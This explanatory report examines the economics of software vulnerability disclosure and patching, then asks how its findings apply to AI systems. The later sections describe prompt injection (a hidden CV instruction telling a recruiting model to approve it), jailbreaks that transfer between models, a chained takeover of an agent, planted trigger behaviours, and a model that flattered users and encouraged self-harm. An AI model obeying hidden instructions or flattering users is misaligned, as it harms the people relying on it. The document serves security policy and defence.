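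A count of exploited flaws, like Mosk's, would rise by only two even after the wave of attempts described in The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*.

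## Can disclosure reduce harm even if it brings more attacks?

In the earlier example of 10,000 servers, disclosure reduced break-ins only because nearly all the owners patched in time. In practice, that depends on how quickly vendors write patches and owners install them. Researchers have measured both, but losses are much harder to measure, so any overall comparison of disclosure with secrecy still relies on models.

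### Do vendors hurry once a flaw is public?

The best-known estimate comes from the study of CERT/CC and SecurityFocus records discussed earlier, by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010). They estimated that when a flaw has no patch yet, disclosure multiplies the chance of one appearing on any given day by nearly two and a half. This is a hazard ratio like the ones for first attacks, but here a higher value is better because it means faster patching. Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of finishing the patch on each day that a flaw stays secret. Half of such flaws will have a patch after 69 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, half will have one after 28 days.

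They also found that vendors fixed severe flaws faster, that open-source developers were quicker than companies selling closed software, and that vendors responded more slowly to flaws CERT/CC hadn't published. At the time, CERT/CC normally published flaws 45 days after the first report, so vendors that dealt with it already expected a deadline.

A re-analysis of data that the team released seems to support them, but its author misread the result. The Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) covers 2,081 patch releases for flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner than public ones. The blogger suspected that people tend to report the worst flaws privately and that vendors fix the worst flaws first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that patches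 take 35% longer when only the vendor knows about the flaw.

However, the 35% is an increase in the daily rate at which patches appear, so private reports got patches *sooner*. Severe flaws also have a positive coefficient in the same model, which supports this reading, since vendors presumably don't leave severe flaws until last. The printed coefficients also imply that the effect changed from year to year. For a flaw of average severity, private reports were patched at 2.8 times the rate of public flaws in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003, so publicity was associated with faster patches only in 2003.

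This doesn't refute the 2010 estimate, because finders often go public after a vendor has ignored a private report, which makes public flaws look slow to fix even if publicity speeds up patching. The blog's model explains little of the variation in patching times and can't correct for finders' reasons for publishing. But those reasons can also bias the estimate the other way. If finders tend to publish when they hear that a patch is nearly ready, publication will seem to have sped up the patch. Publicity probably makes vendors patch faster, but the factor of two and a half is less certain than it looks.

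Better evidence that vendors respond to the danger of exposure comes from flaws that several of them share. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, found that the time a vendor took to patch depended on who else had the same flaw, including both competitors and vendors in other markets. A slow vendor might lose customers to a competitor that patches quickly. A vendor in another market can't take those customers, but its patch can still reveal the flaw to attackers before everyone else has fixed it.

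Deadlines rely on the same fear, and they seem to work without finders often having to carry out the threat. Project Zero published 95 of 2,131 flaws (4.5%) without a patch. In *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (2022), Ryan Schoen of the team reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Vendors missed the deadline for only one flaw in 2021, although they needed a two-week grace period for 14% of them. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, the public list of reports sent from June to December 2025, had no open entries by 17 March 2026. Some of those flaws may remain unfixed, because an entry also closes when the vendor declines to fix the flaw.

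These figures have no comparison group. Few companies want Google to publish a flaw they haven't fixed, and an unknown researcher with the same deadline might get a slower response. Vendors may also meet Google's deadlines by moving engineers away from other people's reports. The 30-day deadline planned for 2028 is well below the 52-day average, so vendors would need another large speed-up to meet it.

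### Do users hurry?

Eric Rescorla's *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003) measured how long web server owners took to install a fix after developers announced serious flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on 30 July 2002. Rescorla regularly probed a set of vulnerable servers and found that more than two thirds were still vulnerable two weeks after the announcement. Many administrators acted only in September, when a worm called Slapper began to spread through one of the flaws.

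Slapper fits neither side of the argument well. The worm's author learned of the flaw from the announcement, but most administrators didn't respond to it by installing the fix that was already available. Some installed it because of the worm, so part of the protection came from the attacks.

Later studies found that slow patching was normal. In *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024) followed more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations from 2000 to 2018, all of which used Apache, a free program that runs websites. The researchers looked up old copies of each organisation's site in the Internet Archive, which often recorded its Apache version, and compared that with the dates on which Apache's developers had disclosed and fixed each flaw.

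*Software Vulnerability Management* (2024), a summary by the economics institute NBER of a paper it issued, reports that 68% of the organisations studied were running software with a publicly known severe flaw in an average month. A fixed version was available to 57% of all the organisations, so about five in six of those exposed could have solved the problem by updating.

The true share of vulnerable servers may be lower. Linux distributors often add a security fix to an old version of a program without changing its version number, so some servers that looked vulnerable may have been safe. Careful administrators also sometimes hide the version number, and those servers wouldn't appear in the data.

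Murciano-Goroff and colleagues could explain only a little of the difference in how quickly organisations updated. Being in finance, health care or government made no consistent difference, and neither did a recent data breach in the same industry or state. The difficulty of updating mattered more. Organisations updated faster when a release fixed more severe flaws, but more slowly when it also contained minor fixes or new features, which can break things that depend on the old behaviour. Organisations that rented servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google were 11 to 20% less likely to have a severe flaw they could have fixed.

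Renting a server helps most if someone else also maintains its software. After the PHP flaws of October 2026, IPinfo found that hosting companies had patched their servers within two days, but most cloud servers had not been patched by then.

Organisations ought to fix the flaws in CISA's catalogue first, because attackers are known to use them. But according to the news site CyberScoop, Verizon's researchers studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had completely fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with software vulnerabilities, which have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in.

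The security company Qualys, which supplied some of Verizon's data, counts each affected machine separately. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of the cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% a year earlier. About 9% seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. Yet the median time from detecting a case to closing it was only nine days. This can be consistent with Verizon's 43 days if organisations fix most machines quickly and take much longer over the last few. A company that repairs 60 of its 100 computers in the first week and the last one on day 43 has a median repair time of under a week, but it still has the flaw for six weeks. An attacker may need only one unrepaired computer to get into the network.

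Abbasi thinks manual patching has reached its limit and recommends automated patching, which Qualys sells. Over four annual rounds of data, the number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and companies fell further behind despite closing more cases than ever. Some of that growth could come from Qualys gaining customers or from CISA listing more flaws. However, the share of cases left open after four weeks also rose, and that share doesn't depend directly on the number of customers.

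### What automatic updates change

Automatic updates remove the step where most of the delay occurs. *The Attack of the Clones* (2015) examined 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs, including browsers and document readers, on 8.4 million computers. When an exploit for a flaw came out, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch. Patches reached half of a program's users significantly sooner if the program updated itself.

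Patches didn't protect everyone, because a computer can hold several copies of the same faulty code. Researchers found 80 flaws in code shared by two of the programs they studied. The patches for the two programs came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days. A user whose browser had updated itself could still be attacked through an old document reader, and attackers could by then learn from the browser's patch where to look. The researchers also demonstrated attacks that opened old versions of programs that users had forgotten to remove.

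Companies have reasons to keep automatic updates off on important machines. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. A hospital that tests each update for a week reduces the risk of installing a faulty one but remains open to attack in the meantime, and disclosure makes that wait more dangerous.

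### Why neither extreme is best

Economists have tried to work out how long a finder should keep a flaw secret, given how vendors and users behave. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a public body such as CERT/CC that knows about a flaw and decides when to publish it. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, while most of the losses from a late patch fall on its customers, so without outside pressure the vendor takes longer than is best for society as a whole.

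The public body can change this by threatening to publish the flaw after a deadline. If the flaw becomes public before the patch is ready, attacks on customers increase, and the vendor suffers some of the damage through angry customers and lost sales. A shorter deadline therefore makes the vendor work faster. The best deadline is somewhere between immediate publication, which would expose customers to informed attackers before anyone could have written a patch, and unlimited secrecy, which would let the vendor take its time. With that deadline, the vendor sometimes releases the patch on the exact day it falls due.

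The result depends on how much of its customers' losses the vendor bears. No deadline would be needed if the vendor bore all of them. If it bore none, it would ignore the deadline, and publication would only hurt its customers. A small company whose product nobody reviews, or a volunteer with no sales to lose, may bear close to none.

Arora and his two co-authors also considered the case where some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature. This makes early publication less harmful, so the best deadline becomes shorter. But total harm can rise, because the public body now publishes earlier and some users have no workaround. In their model, more time also doesn't always produce a better patch.

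Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010) are less favourable to disclosure in *Network Security*, mainly because their model leaves out vendors that are slow to patch. In it, a company finds a flaw in software it has already sold and decides whether to announce it along with an update. Hackers can work out the flaw from the announcement. Installing the update takes effort, so only customers with enough to lose will do it, and the rest are worse off than if the company had said nothing. Forcing companies to disclose every flaw therefore doesn't always make society better off. If disclosure also led to faster patches, as it does in the 2008 model, the case for a legal duty to disclose would be stronger.

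NBER's summary of the Apache study likewise suggests that quick, compulsory disclosure of all flaws may help attackers more than the organisations at risk. The slow patching found in the study gives some support to this, but the study contains no data on attacks. It also covers flaws that Apache disclosed together with a fix, so it can't show how many organisations would have updated if Apache had released the fix without disclosing the flaw. CISA and its partners think fewer would have.

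*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents another model, in which disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply. If searching is expensive, they have to wait for announcements, so secrecy keeps flaws from them. If it's cheap, they will find flaws anyway, and secrecy mostly keeps users uninformed. On this reasoning, AI tools that find flaws for a few dollars strengthen the case for disclosure, even though they also turn patches into exploits.

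### A break-even example

With some invented numbers, it's possible to see how much depends on the speed of patching. Suppose that if attackers find a secret flaw, they use it sparingly and succeed ten times a day for 300 days, after which a new version of the program happens to remove it. That makes 3,000 successful attacks. If the vendor discloses the flaw together with a patch, attackers succeed 200 times a day at first, and the number halves every ten days as users install the patch. The total is the starting rate times the halving time, divided by the natural logarithm of 2:

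200 × 10 / 0.693 ≈ 2,885

Disclosure is certain to result in 2,885 successful attacks. Secrecy leads to 3,000 if attackers find the flaw and none if they don't. If they find it with probability p, secrecy leads to 3,000p successful attacks on average, so disclosure is better only if p is above 0.96. If users patch twice as fast, so that the rate of successful attacks halves every five days, disclosure leads to only 1,443 and is better if p is above 0.48.

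Few estimates of rediscovery are close to 0.96, although they mostly cover short periods and don't count rediscovery by criminals. But the example favours secrecy by assuming that the flaw disappears after 300 days without a public wave of attacks. The last column of the table instead assumes, as Rescorla did, that this wave eventually comes. The bottom row uses a halving time of 18.5 days, which at a steady rate would leave 35% of machines unpatched after 28 days, as in Qualys's figures for 2025.

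| Attacks halve every | Successful attacks after disclosure | Break-even p if the secret flaw vanishes | Break-even p if it later becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1,443 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 10 days | 2,885 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 18.5 days | 5,334 | none | 0.64 |

At the Qualys rate, disclosure is worse than secrecy in the first scenario even if attackers are certain to find the flaw. The example doesn't show whether real disclosures reduce harm, because nobody knows the right starting rates, and a different ratio between 10 and 200 would change every threshold. Disclosure could also be worthwhile at a much lower p if the secret attacks hit more valuable victims than the public ones.

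Speed matters even more when no patch exists at publication. In this example, each day between publication and the patch adds 200 successful attacks. If the vendor takes 20 days, the delay adds 4,000, which is more than the total number of successful attacks under secrecy.

### The people who never patch

So far the example assumes that everyone patches eventually. Suppose instead that 9% of users never do, roughly the share of cases that Qualys expects to stay open, and that the other 91% patch at the faster rate, halving every five days. If attackers keep trying for 300 days, the results for the two groups are very different:

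| Successful attacks over 300 days | Users who patch (91%) | Users who never patch (9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw stays secret, attackers find it | 2,730 | 270 |
| Flaw disclosed with a patch | 1,313 | 5,400 |

Users who patch gain from disclosure if p is above 0.48, as before. Those who never patch suffer 20 times as many attacks as they would under secrecy, even if attackers were certain to find the flaw. The real difference is probably smaller, because attackers lose interest when few targets remain, and breaking into the same unpatched machine twice may do little extra damage. But an average over all users can hide a large transfer of harm from users who patch to those who don't.

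Some of the second group are careless, but others have no patch to install. A phone or router maker may stop issuing updates while millions of people still use the device. When Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025, it kept issuing security updates to customers who enrolled in an extended programme. Attackers can study each of those updates to find a flaw in the computers of everyone who didn't enrol. Telling the vendor first does little for users without support, since the patch it eventually writes isn't for them. A warning can still help them if they can disconnect the device or afford to replace it.

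*Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) mentions a proposal from economists to make vendors liable for what it costs users to install patches, and other proposals to limit how often vendors release updates. Liability would give vendors a reason to write software with fewer flaws. Fewer releases might save administrators work, but they would also delay finished fixes until the next release date. They could also lead vendors to bundle fixes with new features, and organisations in the Apache study were slow to install such bundles.

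### What this implies for deadlines

A deadline has a much better balance of benefit and harm than immediate publication, because vendors usually meet it. Keep the attack rates from the example, and suppose that a vendor would take 180 days to write a patch without a deadline but 90 days with one. The deadline spares users 90 days of secret attacks, or 900p attacks on average. The wave of attacks after the patch comes either way, so the deadline adds attacks only when the vendor is late. If 4.5% of vendors are late, as with Project Zero's reports, and each leaves users exposed for another 20 days, the deadline adds an average of 4.5% of 4,000, or 180 attacks. It therefore reduces the total number of attacks if p is above 0.2.

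Shortening the deadline to 30 days prevents up to 600p more attacks, or up to 300 when p is 0.5. Each late vendor adds 4,000 attacks, so the share of late vendors can rise from 4.5% to about 12% before the shorter deadline does more harm than good. Project Zero and Anthropic are in effect betting that AI has raised p a great deal and will also help vendors write patches faster. If AI has raised p but doesn't speed up patching, maintainers will miss more deadlines and more of their users will be attacked as a result. Finders could limit the damage by granting extensions to volunteer projects, though vendors that expect an extension have less reason to hurry.

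If attackers are already using a flaw, however, p is 1 and secrecy protects only the users they haven't reached yet. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report such flaws in their products to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

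The Act's rule is narrower than the Chinese rule described earlier, which also covers flaws that nobody has exploited. Even so, dozens of security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that governments would collect details of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or governments could misuse. The Act partly addresses these risks by letting the authority that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries in exceptional cases.

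If the vendor in the example needs 30 days to write a patch, secret attacks at ten a day would succeed 300 times. A leak on the first day that raised attacks to the public rate would lead to 6,000 break-ins. Even if the authorities' warnings stopped every secret attack, the duty would reduce the number of break-ins only if the chance of such a leak stayed below 5%. Authorities may reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk, because secret attackers often choose their victims for their importance. The duty is less than three months old, so it's too early to tell how often its warnings reach victims in time or whether any reports leak.

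The rest of the Act applies from December 2027 and deals more directly with slow patching. Manufacturers will have to turn on automatic security updates by default where suitable, and separate security fixes from new features where technically feasible. The Apache study suggests that this separation would get fixes installed sooner. Manufacturers will also have to support most new products for at least five years. The reporting duty already covers older products, so a manufacturer must report an exploited flaw in a router it no longer supports, but may not have to fix it.

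## Which findings about software carry over to flaws in AI systems?

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns ordinary programs, which a vendor can repair by changing some code and issuing an update. AI systems contain ordinary programs too, but they are built around a model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. Developers produce these weights by training the model on vast amounts of data, so when it misbehaves there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that flaws in such models are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws, but can be easy to exploit.

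### Four kinds of flaw

The programs around an AI model can have ordinary software bugs. Ollama, for example, is a free program that runs language models on a person's own computer and can answer requests over a network. A flaw in Ollama disclosed in 2024 let outsiders run commands on that computer. It got a CVE number and a patch like any other software flaw.

Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to assess job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the CV, and the model may do so.

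A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. The attacker is the person using the model, and the victim is someone else, such as a company the attacker then breaks into. With prompt injection, the victim is usually the person or company using the model. This difference matters a great deal for fixes.

Finally, the flaw can be in what the model has learned. It may repeat memorised private data to strangers, or someone may have tampered with its training so that it behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that open-weight models often pass between many people, any of whom could plant such a behaviour.

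An attack can combine ordinary software flaws with prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to steer the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team found two ordinary flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The team first thought nobody could exploit them, but then combined them with a prompt injection and could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. In a case like this, repairing the ordinary flaws can stop the attack even if the model would still follow hidden instructions.

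### The comparison with software

The table compares the four kinds of flaw on the points that decide how disclosure affects attacks.

| | Ordinary bug | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Flaw in the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many attackers learn of it | Many, through advisories and CVE records | Many, because the general method is public already | Many, because a prompt is easy to copy and post | Few at first, because each flaw belongs to a particular model |
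| Skill and money needed | Little once exploit code is out | Little to write the text, more to get it in front of a system with useful powers | Little to copy one, sometimes a lot to discover one | A lot to find a planted trigger, almost none to use it |
| How often others find it | 3.5% to 22% before the fix in older studies, probably more now | Often, because so many products share the weakness | Often for simple ones, though nobody has a reliable rate | Rarely for a secret trigger, more often for memorised text |
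| Whether a fix exists | Usually | Only partial ones, so owners have to limit the damage | Partial, through filters or more training | Often only retraining or replacing the model |
| How fast it reaches every copy | Weeks to never, because owners must install it | Days or weeks on a hosted service, longer if customers must redesign their own products | Hours to weeks on a hosted model, never for every open-weight copy | The same as for a jailbreak |
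| Whether it works elsewhere | Only where products share code | The idea does, but the effect depends on the product | Sometimes, even between unrelated models | Mostly on models derived from the flawed one |

The findings in the first column match those in the earlier sections, and the best data on AI software confirm that owners update it no faster than other software. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet almost daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for Ollama servers that anyone could reach. For each of five flaws, they listed the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again on the last day. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, 30% to 65% had disappeared, and the rest still ran an old version. Even among the addresses still online, no more than about 8% had upgraded.

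The share of servers running a version with a flaw that let strangers get past access controls fell from 61% to 41% in two months. Xu and colleagues show that this happened mainly because old servers went offline and new ones came online with newer software, so the drop overstates how fast owners were patching.

These figures probably make owners look somewhat worse than they are. An owner who rebuilt a server at a new address, or put it behind a firewall after reading about the flaw, would count as having disappeared. Some of the old servers may also be decoys that researchers set up to watch attacks. The most common version over the year was 0.1.33, the last before the fix for the 2024 flaw, and a researcher would choose that version for a decoy. Ollama also has no built-in password check, so the most careful owners are unlikely to leave it open to the internet.

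### Fixes that work most of the time

SQL injection is an old flaw in which a database runs text typed by a visitor as a command. Programmers can eliminate it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. He also warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can endlessly reword a request.

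David C recommends limiting what a successful attack can do. If a model reads emails from strangers, it should have no more power over the user's files and accounts than a stranger would. So even when the developer can't fix a prompt injection flaw, disclosing it can protect people who respond by taking powers away from the system. Administrators do something similar when they switch off a vulnerable feature while waiting for a patch, but with prompt injection they may have to leave it off.

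Developers can block particular jailbreaks more directly, usually with a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. In June 2026 Anthropic added one to its model Claude Fable 5 to stop a reported jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts with similar wording tend to fail together, and Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. A company that hosts a model can also notice the failed attempts and ban the user. But the fix lowers the attacker's chances without removing the flaw, and it continues to cause refusals for honest users.

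Software patches are less final than this contrast suggests. *P2Patch* (2026) found several official fixes for CVEs that left open another route to the same flaw. Attackers may not be able to reach every such route, but some were still open in August 2026. Once a developer finds one, however, a second patch can normally close it permanently.

### One jailbreak, two kinds of model

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a business partner controls, so the developer can change it for everyone at once. Fable 5 shows how quickly this can happen. Three days after the model's release on 9 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to it, because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards against helping with hacking. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time. It couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut the model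 off for everyone. Simon Willison, who was running a script to detect the shutdown, recorded losing access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order (Willison 2026).

Switching a model off doesn't fix it, and Fable 5 returned with its new classifier only on 1 July. Part of its time offline went on talks with the government, so the delay doesn't show how long the fix took. Other fixes to hosted systems have varied in speed. Townsend of SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI fixed one flaw in its agents in June 2026, four days after hearing about it. According to The Record, a prompt injection flaw reported on 18 June 2025 was fixed only by early August.

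If the same jailbreak worked on an open-weight model, the developer could add a classifier to the official download, but anyone running a copy could remove it. The developer could also release a retrained version, but people who want to misuse the model have no reason to install it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that websites can stop offering a model, which deters casual users, but that determined ones can get a copy elsewhere. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month.

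An invented example shows what this does to the case for telling the developer first. Say that people try a published jailbreak 1,000 times a day, that it always works until there is a fix, and that the fix then blocks 99% of attempts. These are the successful uses in the first 100 days after publication:

| | Publish at once | Publish after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, fixed in 1 day | 1,990 | 1,000 |
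| Hosted model, fixed in 30 days | 30,700 | 1,000 |
| Open-weight model | 100,000 | 100,000 |

For the hosted model, waiting for a fix before publishing the jailbreak cuts misuse by half if the fix takes a day and by a factor of about 30 if it takes a month. These figures leave out people who find the jailbreak themselves during the wait. For the open-weight model, waiting only postpones the misuse, and an embargo has no natural end, because attackers can keep running a copy without the fix.

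But the 100,000 greatly overstates the harm publication would cause. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of versions of open-weight models with the safeguards removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that current safeguards typically fail when someone modifies the model. A person who can download an unrestricted copy gains little from a prompt that gets past the safeguards. It is better to look for such flaws before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues think leaving out whole scientific fields can work fairly well, but it's unclear whether this can be done for hacking, because it overlaps so much with defending computers.

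Open-weight models are more like ordinary software when a flaw harms whoever runs the copy. A company whose customer-service program uses an open-weight model wants to know about prompt injections and planted behaviour, and has reason to install a corrected version, though the Ollama data show that it may not do so promptly. Someone who finds a phrase that triggers planted behaviour could name the affected model, so that owners know to replace it, without publishing the phrase.

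### Attacks that work on more than one model

Two programs normally share a flaw because they share code, but a jailbreak can work on models that different companies trained separately. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks against one open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then tried them unchanged on other models. The attacks succeeded about 21% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 36% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all hosted models from 2025. On two small open-weight models, from Meta and Google, they succeeded 41% and 44% of the time. A 2026 survey, *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, compared many methods and found that the one that transferred best succeeded only about 43% of the time on average.

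Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak developed on one model is more likely to work on another if it works well on the first and the two models represent text similarly internally. When they trained a stand-in model to imitate the target's answers to harmless questions, attacks developed on the stand-in worked better on the target. An attacker can therefore practise on an unmonitored private stand-in and send the hosted model only the attempts most likely to succeed. Bans and monitoring deter such an attacker less than one who experiments on the hosted model.

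Transfer between models also makes it harder to decide when to publish. If a jailbreak had a 30% chance of working on each of five other developers' models, and the chances were independent, it would work on at least one of them 83% of the time. In practice the chance is probably lower, because a jailbreak that fails on one model is more likely to fail on similar ones. Still, a finder who tells one developer and publishes once that developer has fixed the flaw may well expose another company's users. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies don't pass such reports on by default, so the finder has to contact each of them. Telling more companies makes a leak more likely, as in software embargoes that involve dozens of vendors.

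### Is openness the wrong lesson to borrow?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers took over conclusions from the debate about software flaws without checking whether they fit. They accept that disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but deny that one can assume this for AI research. In their framework, the balance depends on:

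- whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway;
- how well attackers and defenders can understand and apply it;
- how many more people would look for a defence if they knew;
- whether a good defence exists at all;
- how hard it is to put that defence in place everywhere.

By these standards, software flaws are a favourable case for disclosure. Criminals may find the flaw themselves, a few programmers can usually write a patch, and an update can distribute it worldwide. The case is much weaker for a new method of imitating voices, because it helps fraudsters and a software update can't make people better at recognising a fake voice. Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to use a paper but couldn't have made the discovery themselves.

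Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research that people could misuse, which is a broader subject than flaws in AI systems. Their argument applies best to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak gives an attacker a capability to use against people who may have no defence. It hardly applies to a bug in Ollama. For a jailbreak of a hosted model, one of their factors favours disclosure, because the defence reaches everyone almost immediately, but another weighs against it, because the defence is imperfect.

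Their first factor also appears in a draft scale that Anthropic published for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. In one example, a jailbreak gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. That would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

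Publishing a jailbreak can become less dangerous over time, even without a fix, as other tools gain the same capabilities. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the best hosted ones. If so, a jailbreak may give attackers little new after a year, but only because open-weight models would by then give everyone the same capability.

The dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about this factor. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but others could check the claim.

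### What secrecy costs

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that there is already too much secrecy. Developers often require people who report jailbreaks to sign agreements that bar them from discussing their findings, even after a fix. Users and governments then can't tell how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies respond. Developers may also prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a record that they knew of the danger could be used against them in court. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models, so the two have a stake in better terms for testers.

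However, they don't support full disclosure. They think a powerful jailbreak is too dangerous to post before the developer has fixed it. Even after a fix, they would let researchers describe their work only in general terms, without the full prompts. This meets much of Shevlane and Dafoe's concern, because it withholds the prompt an attacker needs. Policymakers can still learn that a safeguard failed and how badly, which is mainly what they need to know.

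Secrecy can also leave weak fixes untested. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which starting in May 2025 had Britain's AI Security Institute attack its safeguards against biological misuse. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, OpenAI made changes, and the institute attacked again. By the end of the most intensive period, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full system, and it set off many warnings while developing them. But it worked privately, with access that ordinary researchers don't get, so its results support outside testing more than publication.

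Another objection is that keeping a jailbreak secret achieves little if attackers can easily find others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Each jailbreak worked on a wide variety of harmful requests.

For jailbreaks, the rediscovery risk that matters is the chance that an attacker finds any jailbreak that works. Suppose a model has 200 equally good jailbreaks and an attacker finds one at random. The chance that it is the one a researcher has just reported is only 0.5%. By the standards of the software studies, a rate that low would be a strong argument for keeping the flaw secret, but the attacker already has a jailbreak that works just as well.

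The value of a fix depends on how many jailbreaks it blocks. If a model has 200 and the developer blocks only the reported one, 199 remain, which is the situation Rescorla feared in software. If the fix covers a family of 50 related ones, 150 remain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google is less optimistic, saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Even if the supply of jailbreaks is endless, publishing one makes a difference to people who would never search for a jailbreak but would copy one from social media.

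### Which results should hold

Some findings about software should apply to AI flaws much more widely than others because they depend less on patches, owners and targets.

| Finding about software | Where it should hold for AI | What that assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts surge after a flaw and its exploit code become public | Ordinary bugs | Attackers can scan for AI software as they do for web servers |
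| Attacks come sooner if the finder doesn't tell the vendor first | Ordinary bugs, and most flaws in hosted models | The developer uses the private period to finish a fix |
| Vendors work faster under threat of publication | Any flaw that the developer can fix | The finder is free to publish, and bad publicity costs more than the fix |
| Owners are slow to install patches | Ordinary bugs, and products built on open-weight models | Owners have to act themselves |
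| Attackers use roughly 1% of published flaws or fewer | Ordinary bugs with CVE numbers | AI software attracts attackers about as much as other software |
| Between 3.5% and 22% of serious flaws have a second finder before the fix | Ordinary bugs, probably as a minimum | People search AI software at least as hard as they searched browsers and phones |

The third row's finding, that deadlines speed up patches, may not apply to many jailbreak reports. Project Zero can threaten to publish flaws in Apple's software because it hasn't signed anything that forbids it, but a researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement can't make that threat.

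No row in the table gives an attack rate for jailbreaks, because the software studies relied on traces that attacks leave on their targets. Someone who jailbreaks a model does it from their own account, and a victim's computer is involved only later, if ever. If an attack follows, the alert looks the same whether or not a model helped write the code. The company that hosts the model can search its records for the prompt, but if the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, there may be no record to search.

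## What has been observed after flaws in AI systems were published?

Most of the direct evidence concerns ordinary bugs in AI software, because attacks on them leave the same traces as attacks on any other server. From the start of 2025 to the end of August 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group recorded 2,076 flaws in software for AI, more than 1,500 of which became public in 2026. About half of the 2026 flaws were in programs for building AI agents, and another 212 were in software that runs models or passes requests to them. According to Help Net Security, Google could confirm attacks on only a handful of the 2,076. Infosecurity Magazine adds that Google had not yet seen a zero-day used against AI infrastructure, so all the attacks it knew about came after disclosure. But few security companies have been monitoring this software for long, and they could easily have missed an attack on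 an unknown flaw.

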